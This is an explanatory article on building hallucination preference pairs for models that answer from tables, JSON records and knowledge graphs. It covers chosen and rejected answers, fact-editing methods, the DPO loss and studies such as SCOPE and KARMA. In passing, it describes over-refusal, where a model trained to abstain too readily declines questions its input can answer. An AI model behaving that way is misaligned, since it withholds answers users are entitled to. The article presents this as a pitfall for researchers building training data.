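# Hallucination preference pairs for language models that answer from structured data

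## What is a hallucination preference pair, and what does structured input change?

Language models often answer from supplied data, such as a product table, a patient's record, or the reply of a hotel-booking system. They sometimes write things that the data does not support, which researchers call hallucination. One remedy is further training on *preference pairs*. Each pair consists of one input and two answers, one marked as better than the other. Training makes the better one, the *chosen answer*, more likely relative to the *rejected answer*, which many papers call the negative. In a hallucination preference pair, the input supports the chosen answer but not the rejected one.

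*Structured input* is data with explicit fields or relations. A table is structured, and so is a JSON record, which lists named fields and their values. Knowledge graphs store each fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Bobby Moore, country of citizenship, United Kingdom). A citation graph links papers to the papers they cite. Tool definitions are also structured, since they list the functions a model may call and the arguments each function takes. A newspaper article can contain the same facts, but it doesn't mark where each one begins and ends.

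Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation of a popular training program, describes a preference pair as three fields named prompt, chosen and rejected. In its smallest example, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". Blue is the better answer because of the colour of the sky, which the prompt doesn't state. In a hallucination pair, the prompt contains the evidence that makes the chosen answer better.

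### Faithfulness and factuality

*SCOPE* (Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from medicine. A table has one row for a patient: 45 years old, male, persistent cough, pneumonia, antibiotics. If a model writes that a 45-year-old man with pneumonia "is given antibiotics", it uses only information from the table. If it writes "is given amoxicillin" instead, it names a drug that the table does not mention. The sentence is still plausible and may well be true, since amoxicillin is a common antibiotic for pneumonia.

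*Faithfulness* is an answer's agreement with the given input, and *factuality* is its agreement with the world. The amoxicillin sentence is unfaithful even if it is factual. It is an *unsupported answer*, meaning one that the input contradicts or does not contain, whether or not it is true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a clearer example, in which the input gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998. The model's answer is the real year but is unfaithful because it contradicts the input, while 2001 would have been faithful but false.

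Someone building pairs can judge faithfulness just by comparing the answer with the evidence supplied to the model. They can see that the word amoxicillin is missing from the row, for example, without knowing any medicine. Judging factuality requires an outside authority, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out.

An unsupported answer can contradict its input, as the Google answer does, or add to it, as the amoxicillin answer does. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues had people and models mark errors in texts written from data, and they labelled these two kinds of error "contradictory" and "not checkable". In their weather example, a claim of mostly clear skies contradicts a forecast with rain on Monday and Wednesday, while a claim of strong winds is not checkable because the forecast has no wind speeds.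 Many papers use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination instead, but "contradiction" and "addition" are safer because the older terms have shifted in meaning. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) defines an extrinsic hallucination as added information that a reader cannot infer from the input document, while *The Map of Misbelief* defines it as content with no grounding in the model's training data.

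It is debatable whether a true addition should count as an error, but Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) counted it as one in *RAGTruth*. Their annotators marked hallucinations in nearly 18,000 responses, including claims that a restaurant takes credit cards when the data didn't cover this. They were strict because models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date. They also gave these passages an extra label so that others could apply a looser standard. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, over 90% of the additions were erroneous. Those systems were much weaker, and a current model's additions are probably true more often. Still, a reader of the patient's write-up cannot tell which details came from the record, and that alone is a reason to be strict.

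### One record in four versions

Suppose a database holds this fictional record: `{"name": "Harrow Quay Museum", "architect": "Ines Varga", "opened": 1931}`. A user asks when the museum opened. Small changes to the record lead to quite different preference pairs.

| Record | Builder's rule | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact, 1931 | None needed | "1931" | "1913" |
| Year changed to 1913 | Follow the record | "1913" | "1931" |
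| Two rows, 1931 and 1913 | Report the disagreement | "The rows disagree: 1931 and 1913" | "1931" |
| Year removed | Abstain | "The record has no opening year" | "1931" |

When the record is intact, "1913" is a *factual-error negative*, a rejected answer made by changing a value, entity or relation in a correct answer. Naming the wrong architect when asked about the architect would be another. "1931, after six years of construction" could also be a rejected answer, because it adds a detail that isn't in the record.

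Suppose the year in the record is changed to 1913, but the museum is famous enough for the model to have learned 1931 in training. The record is now a *conflicting input*, one that contradicts itself or what the model learned. If the model's job is to report what is in the database, "1913" is right and "1931" is unsupported. If its job is to catch bad entries, the best answer gives 1913 and adds that the year looks wrong. The record doesn't show which job the model has, so the builder has to state a rule and apply it to every pair.

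Models sometimes correct false input without being asked. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, swapped entities in triples and had nine open-weight models turn the triples into sentences. One altered triple dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013. Llama 4 Scout was told to preserve all values exactly, but it wrote 1620, the true year. On average, though, the altered triples lowered faithfulness by only about 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5, so this failure is occasional in these models and no longer general.

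A table with two rows for the museum, one with 1931 and one with 1913, also needs a rule. The builder might want the model to report both years, trust the newer row, or decline to answer. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) chose such a rule for tables with deliberately damaged cells in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*. Their rule was to correct a bad value if the table allowed a reliable correction, and otherwise to leave the row out of the calculation. They found that pointing out the damaged cells was not enough. Models that could run code scored 39.0 to 59.1 percentage points higher on tables with the repairs already made than on tables with the same cells only marked, even though the prompt for the marked tables explained the rule. A preference pair needs the correct answer, which marking bad cells doesn't supply.

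Finally, deleting the year gives a *missing-information input*, one that lacks the entity, field or tool needed to answer. The chosen answer is now an *abstention*, a statement that the input does not allow an answer, and the rejected answer is "1931", even if the museum did open in 1931. A model can also learn to abstain when the input does allow an answer, such as when the record still includes the year. This is called *over-refusal*.

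### Editing the answer and editing the input

The answer "1931" is chosen in one row of the table above and rejected in the other three. The label therefore applies to an answer together with its input, so a dataset builder who reuses an answer with a different record has to label it again.

A builder can therefore make a pair by editing either the answer or the input. Editing the answer leaves the record unchanged and puts an error into a correct answer, such as changing 1931 to 1913. Editing the input changes the record so that a previously correct answer becomes wrong. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) edits the input. It takes triples from Wikidata, a public knowledge base, such as those stating that Bobby Moore was a citizen of the United Kingdom and that Charles III is its head of state. It then makes Moore an American and Željko Komšić the American head of state, and produces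 a passage to match. When the question asks for the head of state of Moore's country, the chosen answer is Komšić. The rejected answer, which the paper calls "stubborn", is Charles III, the correct answer outside the passage.

Editing the answer shows the model a definite mistake, but the model has often memorized the chosen answer already, so it can prefer 1931 to 1913 without using the record. Both kinds of editing can also introduce a *shortcut*, a surface difference between chosen and rejected answers that lets a model tell them apart without using the input. For example, if every abstention in the data is a long sentence and every rejected answer is a bare number, the model can identify the chosen answer by length alone.

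The builder separately chooses where the wording of the rejected answer comes from. A person, a rule or another model can write it, or the builder can sample it from the model being trained, which makes it an *on-policy answer*. Duong and colleagues use a variant of on-policy sampling in which a second model that cannot see the input supplies some of the words.

### The DPO loss

Both of these groups train with *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), a method that learns from preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it. The older procedure first trains a reward model, a network that scores answers, on people's preferences. It then uses reinforcement learning to raise the score while holding the language model near its starting point. DPO replaces all this with a single loss, a number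 that training tries to make small. For one pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

and training minimizes its average over all pairs. The symbols are as follows.

- $x$ is the input, here the record together with the question.
- $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected answer.
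- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer $y$ given $x$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the *reference model*, the frozen copy of the starting model against which DPO measures change.
- $\log$ is the natural logarithm.
- $\Delta(y)$ is the log-ratio of an answer, the logarithm of its present probability divided by its probability under the reference model. It is positive if training has made that answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely.
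- $\beta$ is a positive number that the builder sets. It scales the log-ratios.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

In an example with $\beta = 0.1$ and the pair with the intact museum record, training starts from a copy of the reference model, as NVIDIA's *Direct Preference Optimization in NeMo RL* also specifies, so both log-ratios are 0. Since $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.693, as it would be for any other pair. Some steps later, the log-ratio of "1931" might be +2 and that of "1913" −3. The model would then give "1931" about 7.4 times its original probability and "1913" about a twentieth of its. The number inside $\sigma$ would be $0.1 \times 2 - 0.1 \times (-3) = 0.5$, and $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.622, so the loss would fall to about 0.474. If training had gone the wrong way, with −3 for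 "1931" and +2 for "1913", the loss would be about 0.974.

Rafailov and colleagues also derive the weight of each pair in the gradient. Apart from the constant factor $\beta$, it is $\sigma$ of the same number with its sign reversed. The weight is 0.5 at the start, about 0.378 after the good steps and about 0.622 after the bad ones, so pairs in the wrong order count for more. A larger $\beta$ brings the loss down sooner. With $\beta = 0.5$, log-ratios of +2 and −3 already give a loss of about 0.079, so moving further from the reference model can reduce it only slightly. The log-ratios affect the loss only through the gap between them, so the loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) traces this effect through several earlier studies.

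Both answers in a pair must share one input because of how the DPO loss is derived. In DPO the reward of an answer is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term, $\beta \log Z(x)$, that is impractical to compute. That term depends on the input alone, so it cancels only when the loss compares two answers to the same input. A pair therefore cannot consist of an original record and an edited one, and each version of the record needs two answers of its own.

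The two versions are still more useful together than separately. Suppose a model ignores the record, so that the number inside $\sigma$ for "1931" over "1913" is always $m$. Its loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$ on the intact record, where "1931" is the chosen answer, and $-\log \sigma(-m)$ on the record with the changed year, where "1913" is. The average of the two losses is smallest at $m = 0$, where it equals $\ln 2$, its value at the start of training. The model therefore cannot improve on the two pairs together without reading the record, whereas on the intact record alone it could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by increasing $m$.

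### What structure makes easier and what it makes harder

The museum record is easy to edit because its facts sit in fields. A builder can change one value, leave everything else as it was, and know which answers the change affects. Prose is harder to edit. When Bi and colleagues swapped an entity in their passages, they had to find every alias and grammatical form of its name. Kochelka and colleagues worked with triples. They had a model give each subject and object a type, such as place or date, and then swapped in another value of the same type.

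Structured input also makes answers easier to check, because a program can compare "1913" with the cell, or run a database query and compare the result. Wrong answers can sometimes be traced to their source as well. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, filled their tables with unique values, which let them trace wrong answers to particular cells. These checks work for short answers. If the answer is a whole sentence about the museum, we still need a way to decide whether it agrees with the record, and Duong and colleagues note that there is no standard way to do that.

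The first problem with structured input is that a language model reads a sequence of text, so a table must be converted into one, for example as Markdown, HTML or JSON. This conversion is called *serialization*. The survey *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025) reports that reordering the input or leaving out the marks that separate its parts has lowered performance by up to 20%. Ma and colleagues found much larger effects in three small models. They wrote the same 256-cell tables both row by row and column by column and had the models look up single values. The row-by-row text was better by 42 to 54 percentage points on tables with 64 rows and 4 columns, while the column-by-column text was better by 35 to 59 points on tables with 4 rows and 64 columns.

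The kind of error also changed. On the wide tables written row by row, one model's answer came from the correct row in 69% of cases and from the correct column in 4%. On the tall tables written column by column, its answer came from the correct column in 77% of cases and from the correct row in 7%. For a museum database, this would mean that a model reading a row-by-row listing with dozens of fields tends to give some other fact about the right museum, while a model reading a column-by-column listing of many museums tends to give the opening year of the wrong one. Results from artificial tables and small models are weak evidence of how the strongest systems behave, but a builder who wants rejected answers to resemble real mistakes should at least look at the text the model will receive.

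Lists of triples probably cause a similar problem. Ma and colleagues gave one model a list of labelled entries, and its accuracy at finding the value that two groups shared fell from 33% to 11% when they scattered each group's entries through a long list. Larger models also make the museum mistake when they read JSON. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (2025) examines 50 failures by GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. A common one was to take the right key from the wrong record, such as the floor area of a different hotel room. Keys with similar meanings, like "name" and "room_name", also confused the models.

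Empty cells are a different problem because they can mean several things. HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019), a standard for health data, has fifteen codes for why a value is absent. For example, nobody asked, the patient declined to answer, or no value can exist, as with the last menstrual period of a male patient. Wikidata distinguishes "unknown value", where a value exists but is not known, from "no value", where there is none. Specialists can confuse the two. A reviewer of *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* suspected that the paper's code counted "no value" entries where its text seemed to describe unknown ones.

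If the museum's "opened" field is empty, the museum may have opened in a year that nobody entered, or it may not have opened yet. "The record has no opening year" is correct in both cases, while "The museum has not opened" is a guess. Niu and colleagues saw some models make similar guesses about restaurants by reading a null value as "false", and they labelled these as hallucinations. The models they tested, which date from 2023, hallucinated most often when writing from JSON records, in 68.6% of responses compared with 29.1% for question answering. In 2026 experiments by Kochelka and colleagues on an easier task, an automatic judge found unsupported information in fewer than 1% of the largest models' outputs.

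A model should not always abstain when a cell is blank, either. *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025) includes a table where the surrounding cells imply the value of a blank one. Language models inferred the value, while systems that translate the question into a database query failed. *Auto-Fill* (2026) cites studies in which up to 45% of real-world tables had missing cells, and it shows tables where the missing value can be worked out from the other cells. A builder who labels every blank as unanswerable will train the model to over-refuse on tables like these. Deleting a field on purpose removes most of the doubt about whether a blank is answerable, because the builder knows the original value and can check that nothing else in the record reveals it.

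## How are wrong answers made by editing facts in a correct one?

Editing an answer takes four steps. Suppose the museum's record gains a fourth field, `"floor_area_m2": 2400`, and a user asks for a one-sentence description. The record supports the answer "Ines Varga designed the Harrow Quay Museum, which opened in 1931 and covers 2,400 square metres."

1. Take the supported answer.
2. Match each fact in it to a field, such as "1931" to `opened`.
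3. Replace one fact and keep every other word.
4. Check that the record does not support the new sentence and that it still reads well.

Matching each value in the sentence to its field in the record is easy if a program wrote the sentence from the record, since that program can record where it put each value. If a person or a language model wrote it, the matching program has to detect that "2,400 square metres" is the value 2400 in a field whose name ends in "m2".

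### The kinds of edit

| Edit | Rejected answer |
|---|---|
| Value | "Ines Varga designed the Harrow Quay Museum, which opened in **1913** and covers 2,400 square metres." |
| Entity | "**Tomas Lindqvist** designed the Harrow Quay Museum, which opened in 1931 and covers 2,400 square metres." |
| Relation | "Ines Varga **founded** the Harrow Quay Museum, which opened in 1931 and covers 2,400 square metres." |
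| Unit | "Ines Varga designed the Harrow Quay Museum, which opened in 1931 and covers 2,400 **square feet**." |
| Omission | "Ines Varga designed the Harrow Quay Museum, which opened in 1931." |
| Addition | "Ines Varga designed the Harrow Quay Museum, which opened in 1931, covers 2,400 square metres **and houses a library**." |

An answer that only leaves out a fact is a special case because the record still supports every word of it. It is worse only if the user wanted all the fields, so it teaches the model to be complete rather than faithful to the record. The other edits can be very small. In legal text, for instance, changing one digit of a citation is enough to make the answer wrong.

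*XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) used edits like these to train a checker, a model that compares triples with a text and lists the facts that the text omits, adds or gets wrong. To create a wrong fact, the researchers changed an element of a triple and left the text alone, so it stayed as fluent as before. The same method can produce preference pairs if the builder writes a new chosen answer for the edited data.

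They replaced entities with others that had appeared elsewhere with the same relation. They also swapped subjects and objects, which would turn "Varga taught Lindqvist" into "Lindqvist taught Varga". They left out symmetric relations such as "shares border with", because swapping the two countries leaves the fact true. Of the 180 edited examples they inspected by hand, 169 contained the intended error with the right label, but only 154 were free of other, unlabelled errors. An edited fact can also be true, for example if Lindqvist was a second architect of the museum.

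Added facts were the hardest errors to detect. With a prompt and no training, GPT-5.1 scored about 78 out of 100 at identifying wrong facts, 82 for omitted facts and 18 for added ones. The model had to find each added fact in the text and write its triple itself, because the data contains triples only for the wrong and omitted facts.

### How edits go wrong

Editing a fact by plain search-and-replace can ruin the sentence. In *KG-FPQ*, Zhu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) built questions with false premises by changing the object of a triple. For example, from the fact that John Lennon died in New York City, they made a question that assumes he died in Liverpool. A language model wrote a question from the true triple, and a program then found the original object in the question and replaced it with the false one.

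They first tried this on 1,000 triples and checked the results by hand. One triple stated that the character Daredevil is present in the work *Daredevil*. The program was supposed to replace only the work, but it also replaced the character, and the question became "Is Czechoslovakia present in the work Czechoslovakia?" The same thing happened whenever the object was the same as the subject or part of it.

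The museum example could have this problem as well. If the Harrow Quay Museum stands in a town named Harrow, replacing "Harrow" with "Dunmere" gives "The Dunmere Quay Museum stands in Dunmere", which is about a different museum. Replacing a number can also change other numbers that contain it. If the museum has 31 rooms and opened in 1931, replacing "31" with "13" also changes the opening year to 1913.

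Some of the questions were faulty before the program edited them. For example, the relation "languages spoken" produced the question "Is John Lennon languages spoken English?" In a preference pair, the chosen answer would have the same fault, so training would reward bad grammar. Zhu and colleagues excluded triples whose object was the subject or part of it, dropped relations that gave incoherent sentences, and corrected many questions by hand.

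In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), a language model lists the exact strings to change in a document. Code then makes the changes, so the model cannot alter anything else. To guard against double replacement, the prompt requires each string to occur only once in the document. In the museum example, the model could list "31 rooms" but not "31". The false answer must also have the same type as the correct one.

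An editing rule sometimes has nothing to change in a text. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) uses a fixed table of substitutions to swap entities, change numbers and insert negations in passages. Many passages had no number to change or no entity from the table, so the program records whether each edit took place. If someone building preference pairs overlooks a failed edit, the chosen and rejected answers are identical and the model learns nothing from the pair.

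A language model can instead rewrite the whole answer, which avoids string matching but gives the builder less control. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) prompts a model to include two or three subtle factual errors in fluent, confident prose, but not to list them, so the builder has to find out afterwards which facts changed. *SeaPO* (2025) prompts a model to introduce one named type of error and then has a model check whether the new answer contains it.

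### Keeping the length constant

Omissions shorten an answer and additions lengthen it, so a model can learn to use length as a shortcut for telling correct answers from wrong ones. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) designed their preference pairs to make this shortcut harder to learn. Their models read two accounts of the same event and extract the pairs of clauses that agree (Overlap), the pairs that contradict each other (Conflict), and the clauses with no counterpart in the other account (Unique). The inputs are prose, but the answers are JSON lists, so errors are easy to count.

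The chosen answer is the reference list. The rejected answer is, where possible, a list that a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, extracted from the same accounts. Hossain and Karmaker sort these lists by their errors. An omission lacks some reference items but contains no wrong ones, while a false positive adds wrong items. A replacement has wrong items in place of right ones, so the list stays about the same length. For omissions and false positives, the number of items may differ from the reference list by at most

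$$\max(1, \mathrm{round}(0.25\,n)),$$

where $n$ is the number of items in the reference list. A list of 8 items can therefore lose or gain up to 2, and a list of 20 up to 5. The target shares depend on the task.

| Task | Replacement | Omission | False positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Conflict | 45% | 15% | 40% |
| Unique (each account) | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Replacements get the largest share because they keep the two lists equally long, so a model can't tell them apart by length. In the Overlap pairs, the rejected list is longer as often as it is shorter, but the shares for Conflict and Unique still leave a length cue. The rejected list is longer in 40% of Conflict pairs and shorter in 15%, so a model that always preferred the shorter list, and guessed when the lengths were equal, would be right 62.5% of the time. In the Unique pairs, a model that preferred the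 longer list would be right 57.5% of the time.

If the small model produced no suitable error, Hossain and Karmaker edited the reference list themselves, taking the wrong items from the same two accounts. For example, a wrong item in a Conflict list could be a pair of clauses that agree. Because these items are on topic, the model being trained can't reject them as irrelevant.

Training Qwen3 8B on these pairs with DPO raised its Overlap score to 46.3 out of 100, from 40.7 with the best prompt, but lowered its Conflict score from 22.7 to 18.6. *Supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model only to reproduce the correct answers, scored 60.0 on Overlap and 50.8 on Conflict. Hossain and Karmaker suggest that DPO gets a weak signal when two lists differ in only a few items. However, they ran DPO at a learning rate 40 times lower than supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show how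 much of the gap is due to the pairs.

### Putting the preference on the edited words

One remedy for a weak signal is to tell the training program which words differ. *KARMA* (Choi, Jeong and Park, 2026) does this with paths through a knowledge graph. One path leads from the internal carotid artery to migraine, then to the drug ergotamine, the gene HTR2A and finally a signalling pathway in cells. KARMA's program finds other paths with the same two ends and the same sequence of relations, and writes them all out in one template, which has *slots* for the entities. The three rejected answers in this example match the chosen one word for word, except that they replace ergotamine with cyproheptadine, methylergometrine or cyclobenzaprine.

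For each path, the program takes every entity between the two ends, counts how many of the paths contain it, and adds up the counts. The path with the highest total becomes the chosen answer. All the paths exist in the graph, so the graph supports the rejected answers too, and they differ only in having lower totals. When GPT-4 picked the most plausible of four unlabelled candidates, it agreed with the program in 74.8% of 10,000 cases, compared with 25% for guessing. In one case of disagreement, the two paths differed only in which of two hypertension drugs they named. To make hallucination pairs, a builder could keep the template but fill the slot with an entity that the graph does not connect to its neighbours.

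The log-probability of an answer is the sum of one term for each token (a word or part of a word), and each term depends on the tokens before it. The two answers are identical up to the drug's name, so their terms before the name cancel in the DPO loss. The template words after the name are also the same in both answers, but they follow different drug names, so their terms differ and remain in the loss. Choi and colleagues measured how sensitive the DPO loss was to each kind of token and found that it was no more sensitive to the entities in the chosen answer than to the template words.

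Their method, Slot-Parallel Alignment, applies the preference only to the slots. Let $r(e)$ be the log-ratio of an entity $e$, averaged over its tokens. For a chosen entity $e_w$ and a rejected entity $e_l$ in the same slot, the preference loss is

$$\left(r(e_w) - r(e_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Slot-Parallel Alignment sets $\beta = 0.1$, so the loss is smallest when the gap between the two log-ratios is exactly 5, whereas DPO always rewards a wider gap. It also adds a term, with weight 0.5, that raises the chosen entity's own probability, which a wider gap does not guarantee. Another term, with weight 0.1, trains the model to predict the template's words. With the combined loss, entities in the chosen answer counted 2.18 times as much as template words.

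Starting from Qwen2.5 7B, this method beat DPO on all six computer science and chemistry tests. Accuracy on CSBench, a computer science test, was 49.5% compared with 35.6% for DPO, but the gain on a set of chemistry questions was only 2.3 percentage points. DPO had one rejected answer per chosen answer while the new method had several, which may explain part of the difference. The results also depended heavily on how the terms were weighted. Lowering the weight of the chosen-entity term from 0.5 to 0.1 cut accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, from 52.2% to 23.5%. All these tests measure what the model knows without access to the graph, so they can't show whether it would follow a record more faithfully.

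### Entity edits, additions and model size

Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) measured faithfulness directly in *TrueBrief*, but their inputs were news articles rather than structured data. They started with a correct summary and used spaCy, a text-processing program, to find the named entities. A language model replaced these with similar but false values. It then paraphrased some sentences and added unsupported details, so the rejected summary contained both contradictions and additions. If the input were a structured record, its fields would already identify many of the entities.

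Their faithfulness score is the share of a summary's statements that GPT-4o judged the article to support. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, the score was 0.73 with no edited summaries and 0.71 with entity edits alone. It rose to 0.77 when they also added baseless details to a single sentence, but was 0.71 again with heavier additions. They argue that uncontrolled edits can lead a model to learn the style of the chosen summaries instead of their faithfulness. The differences are small, though, and the score of 0.77 has a standard deviation of 0.04.

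The benefit of DPO shrank as the models grew.

| Qwen2.5 model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The larger models had little room to improve. Summaries in which human annotators found no hallucinations averaged only 0.97 on the same score, so a model at 0.96 is about as good as the score can measure. The table is therefore good evidence that these pairs add little when a model already summarizes news faithfully, but not that they would fail with large models on harder inputs. Even the gain for the smallest model is uncertain, because the paper's appendix gives its score after supervised fine-tuning as 0.75.

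Lakara and colleagues also found that one rejected summary per chosen summary worked better than three. With a different preference method, Choi and colleagues found that using four candidates instead of one raised average accuracy in chemistry from 27.9% to 29.5%. The results may differ because Lakara's extra summaries included ones with heavy additions, which had already lowered faithfulness, while Choi's extra paths differed from the chosen one only in their slots.

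### When no value is right

Factual-error negatives give a model practice in telling a supported value from a similar unsupported one, such as 1931 from 1913. They don't teach it when to abstain, because every chosen answer states a value. If a museum's record has no opening year, both years are unsupported, but the model has learned only to prefer one of them. The loss doesn't directly reward the answer "The record has no opening year" because that answer isn't in the pair.

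*RefusalBench* (2025) tests abstention by editing the input. In one example, the model reads that a company bought something for "an undisclosed sum" and is asked how much it cost. In another, it reads about a data theft with no mention of a thief and is asked who stole the data. The model should decline to answer both questions. A builder can't create such a case by swapping one value for another in the answer, because the chosen answer would still state a value that the input lacks.

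## Can a model write its own wrong answers?

The builder chooses the mistake in an edited answer, and the model being trained may never make that mistake. Learning to reject a wrong year does little for a model that always copies years correctly but often adds unsupported details, such as a museum café. The builder could instead let the model answer and keep its wrong answers, but someone would have to find them, which Duong and colleagues considered hard to automate. Their method, SCOPE, deliberately produces errors by hiding the input from the model while it writes parts of the answer.

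### How SCOPE works

SCOPE starts with a *pretrained model*, which has learned to continue text but not yet to do the task, and a dataset of inputs with correct answers. The method has four steps.

1. Split the dataset into two halves.
2. Fine-tune the pretrained model on the first half, so that it can write a sentence from a record.
3. For each input in the second half, generate a rejected answer with the fine-tuned model and the original pretrained model together.
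4. Train the fine-tuned model with DPO. The dataset's own answer is the chosen one, and a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model is the reference model.

In step 3, only the fine-tuned model sees the input. The two models write a single answer one token at a time, and a random draw determines which of them supplies the next token:

$$y_t \sim (1-\alpha_t)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x) + \alpha_t\,\pi_{\mathrm{pre}}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}), \qquad \alpha_t \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(\alpha)$$

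Here $x$ is the input, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model and $\pi_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the pretrained one. The draw $\alpha_t$ is 1 with probability $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise. If it is 1, the pretrained model supplies the token. Both models condition on the answer so far, so the sentence usually stays fluent.

For the museum record, the result might be "Ines Varga designed the Harrow Quay Museum, which opened in 1874 and covers 2,400 square metres on the east bank of the river." The record gives the year as 1931 and doesn't mention the riverbank. In most positions the two models would pick the same token, such as "metres" after "square". Errors arise where the next token depends on the record. Once the pretrained model has written "18", the fine-tuned model can no longer write 1931. Once the pretrained model has written "on the" instead of ending the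 sentence, the fine-tuned model has to complete the phrase with no information from the record.

SCOPE doesn't check that the generated answer is wrong. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the chance that the fine-tuned model supplies every token of a 20-token sentence is less than one in a million. For a two-token answer such as a year, the chance is one in four, and when this happens the rejected answer may be correct. The method therefore suits sentences better than single values, unless the builder discards rejected answers that match the chosen one.

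### Results on tables, triples and records

Duong and colleagues tested SCOPE on four datasets with structured inputs. In ToTTo, the model writes a sentence about highlighted cells in a Wikipedia table, and in FeTaQA, it answers questions about Wikipedia tables. WebNLG's inputs are small knowledge graphs, and E2E's are restaurant records with fields such as price range and area.

They used three automatic scores. For the entailment score, a second model estimates the probability that the answer implies each fact in the input and the probability that the input implies the answer. The score is the lowest of these probabilities. PARENT recall measures how much of the input's content appears in the answer. BLEU measures the overlap in wording with a reference answer. The table compares Llama-2-7B after ordinary fine-tuning on the whole dataset with the same model after SCOPE.

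| Dataset | Entailment score | PARENT recall | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | 46.42 → 51.88 | 80.55 → 86.11 | not available |
| E2E | 92.62 → 94.64 | 86.41 → 87.21 | 41.81 → 38.70 |
| FeTaQA | 39.06 → 42.97 | 78.68 → 83.40 | 39.72 → 38.96 |
| WebNLG | 79.36 → 83.42 | 79.19 → 85.95 | 48.37 → 48.16 |

PARENT recall is a poor measure of hallucination because unsupported additions don't lower it. The entailment score and a human comparison are more relevant. Five people judged 125 pairs of ToTTo descriptions for faithfulness alone, and they preferred SCOPE's description in 40.0% of cases and the ordinary model's in 15.2%. The other 44.8% were ties, including cases where both descriptions contained errors, so the comparison doesn't show how often SCOPE's output was fully supported.

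SCOPE also did worse on some measures. BLEU fell by about three points on E2E, though the drop may be partly harmless. For a restaurant with a price range of £20–25, the ordinary model wrote "moderately priced" while the SCOPE model gave the figures. If the reference answer used the looser phrase, BLEU would give the more faithful text a lower score. The result for the larger Llama-2-13B is harder to dismiss, since its entailment score on E2E fell from 93.39 to 91.61, although on ToTTo it rose from 46.56 to 54.27.

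CLIFF, a rival method, makes its wrong answers by masking part of a correct text and having a model fill the gap. It reached only 46.69 on ToTTo. This is the closest the experiments come to comparing edited errors with sampled ones, but CLIFF also uses a different loss and was designed for smaller models of another type. The choice of loss mattered little for SCOPE. On ToTTo's validation data, SCOPE had an entailment score of 49.3 with ORPO, a preference method without a reference model, and 49.9 with DPO, compared with 46.0 for fine-tuning alone.

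The models in these tests, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, date from 2023 and are far weaker than current systems. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, reran SCOPE on two somewhat newer models, using news summaries. The share of summaries that an automatic checker found fully supported rose from 64.2% to 70.3% for Llama 3 8B and from 63.4% to 68.3% for Qwen2.5 7B. However, both models became worse at giving exact short answers to questions about passages with altered facts. Llama's score fell from 49.2% to 35.7% and Qwen's from 52.5% to 39.3%. The scores may have fallen simply because training on summaries made the answers wordier, but Qwen's responses also contained the right answer less often.

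### Choosing how often to hide the input

The value of $\alpha$ determines how wrong the rejected answers are. Duong and colleagues show this with a table row about Daniel Henry Chamberlain, the 76th governor of South Carolina, who took office on December 1, 1874. At $\alpha = 0$ the generated sentence is correct. At 0.1 it adds that he was the first governor elected by popular vote. At 0.5 it describes him as the 7th governor and a Democrat who took office in 1974. At 0.8 the text is about a Japanese amateur astronomer.

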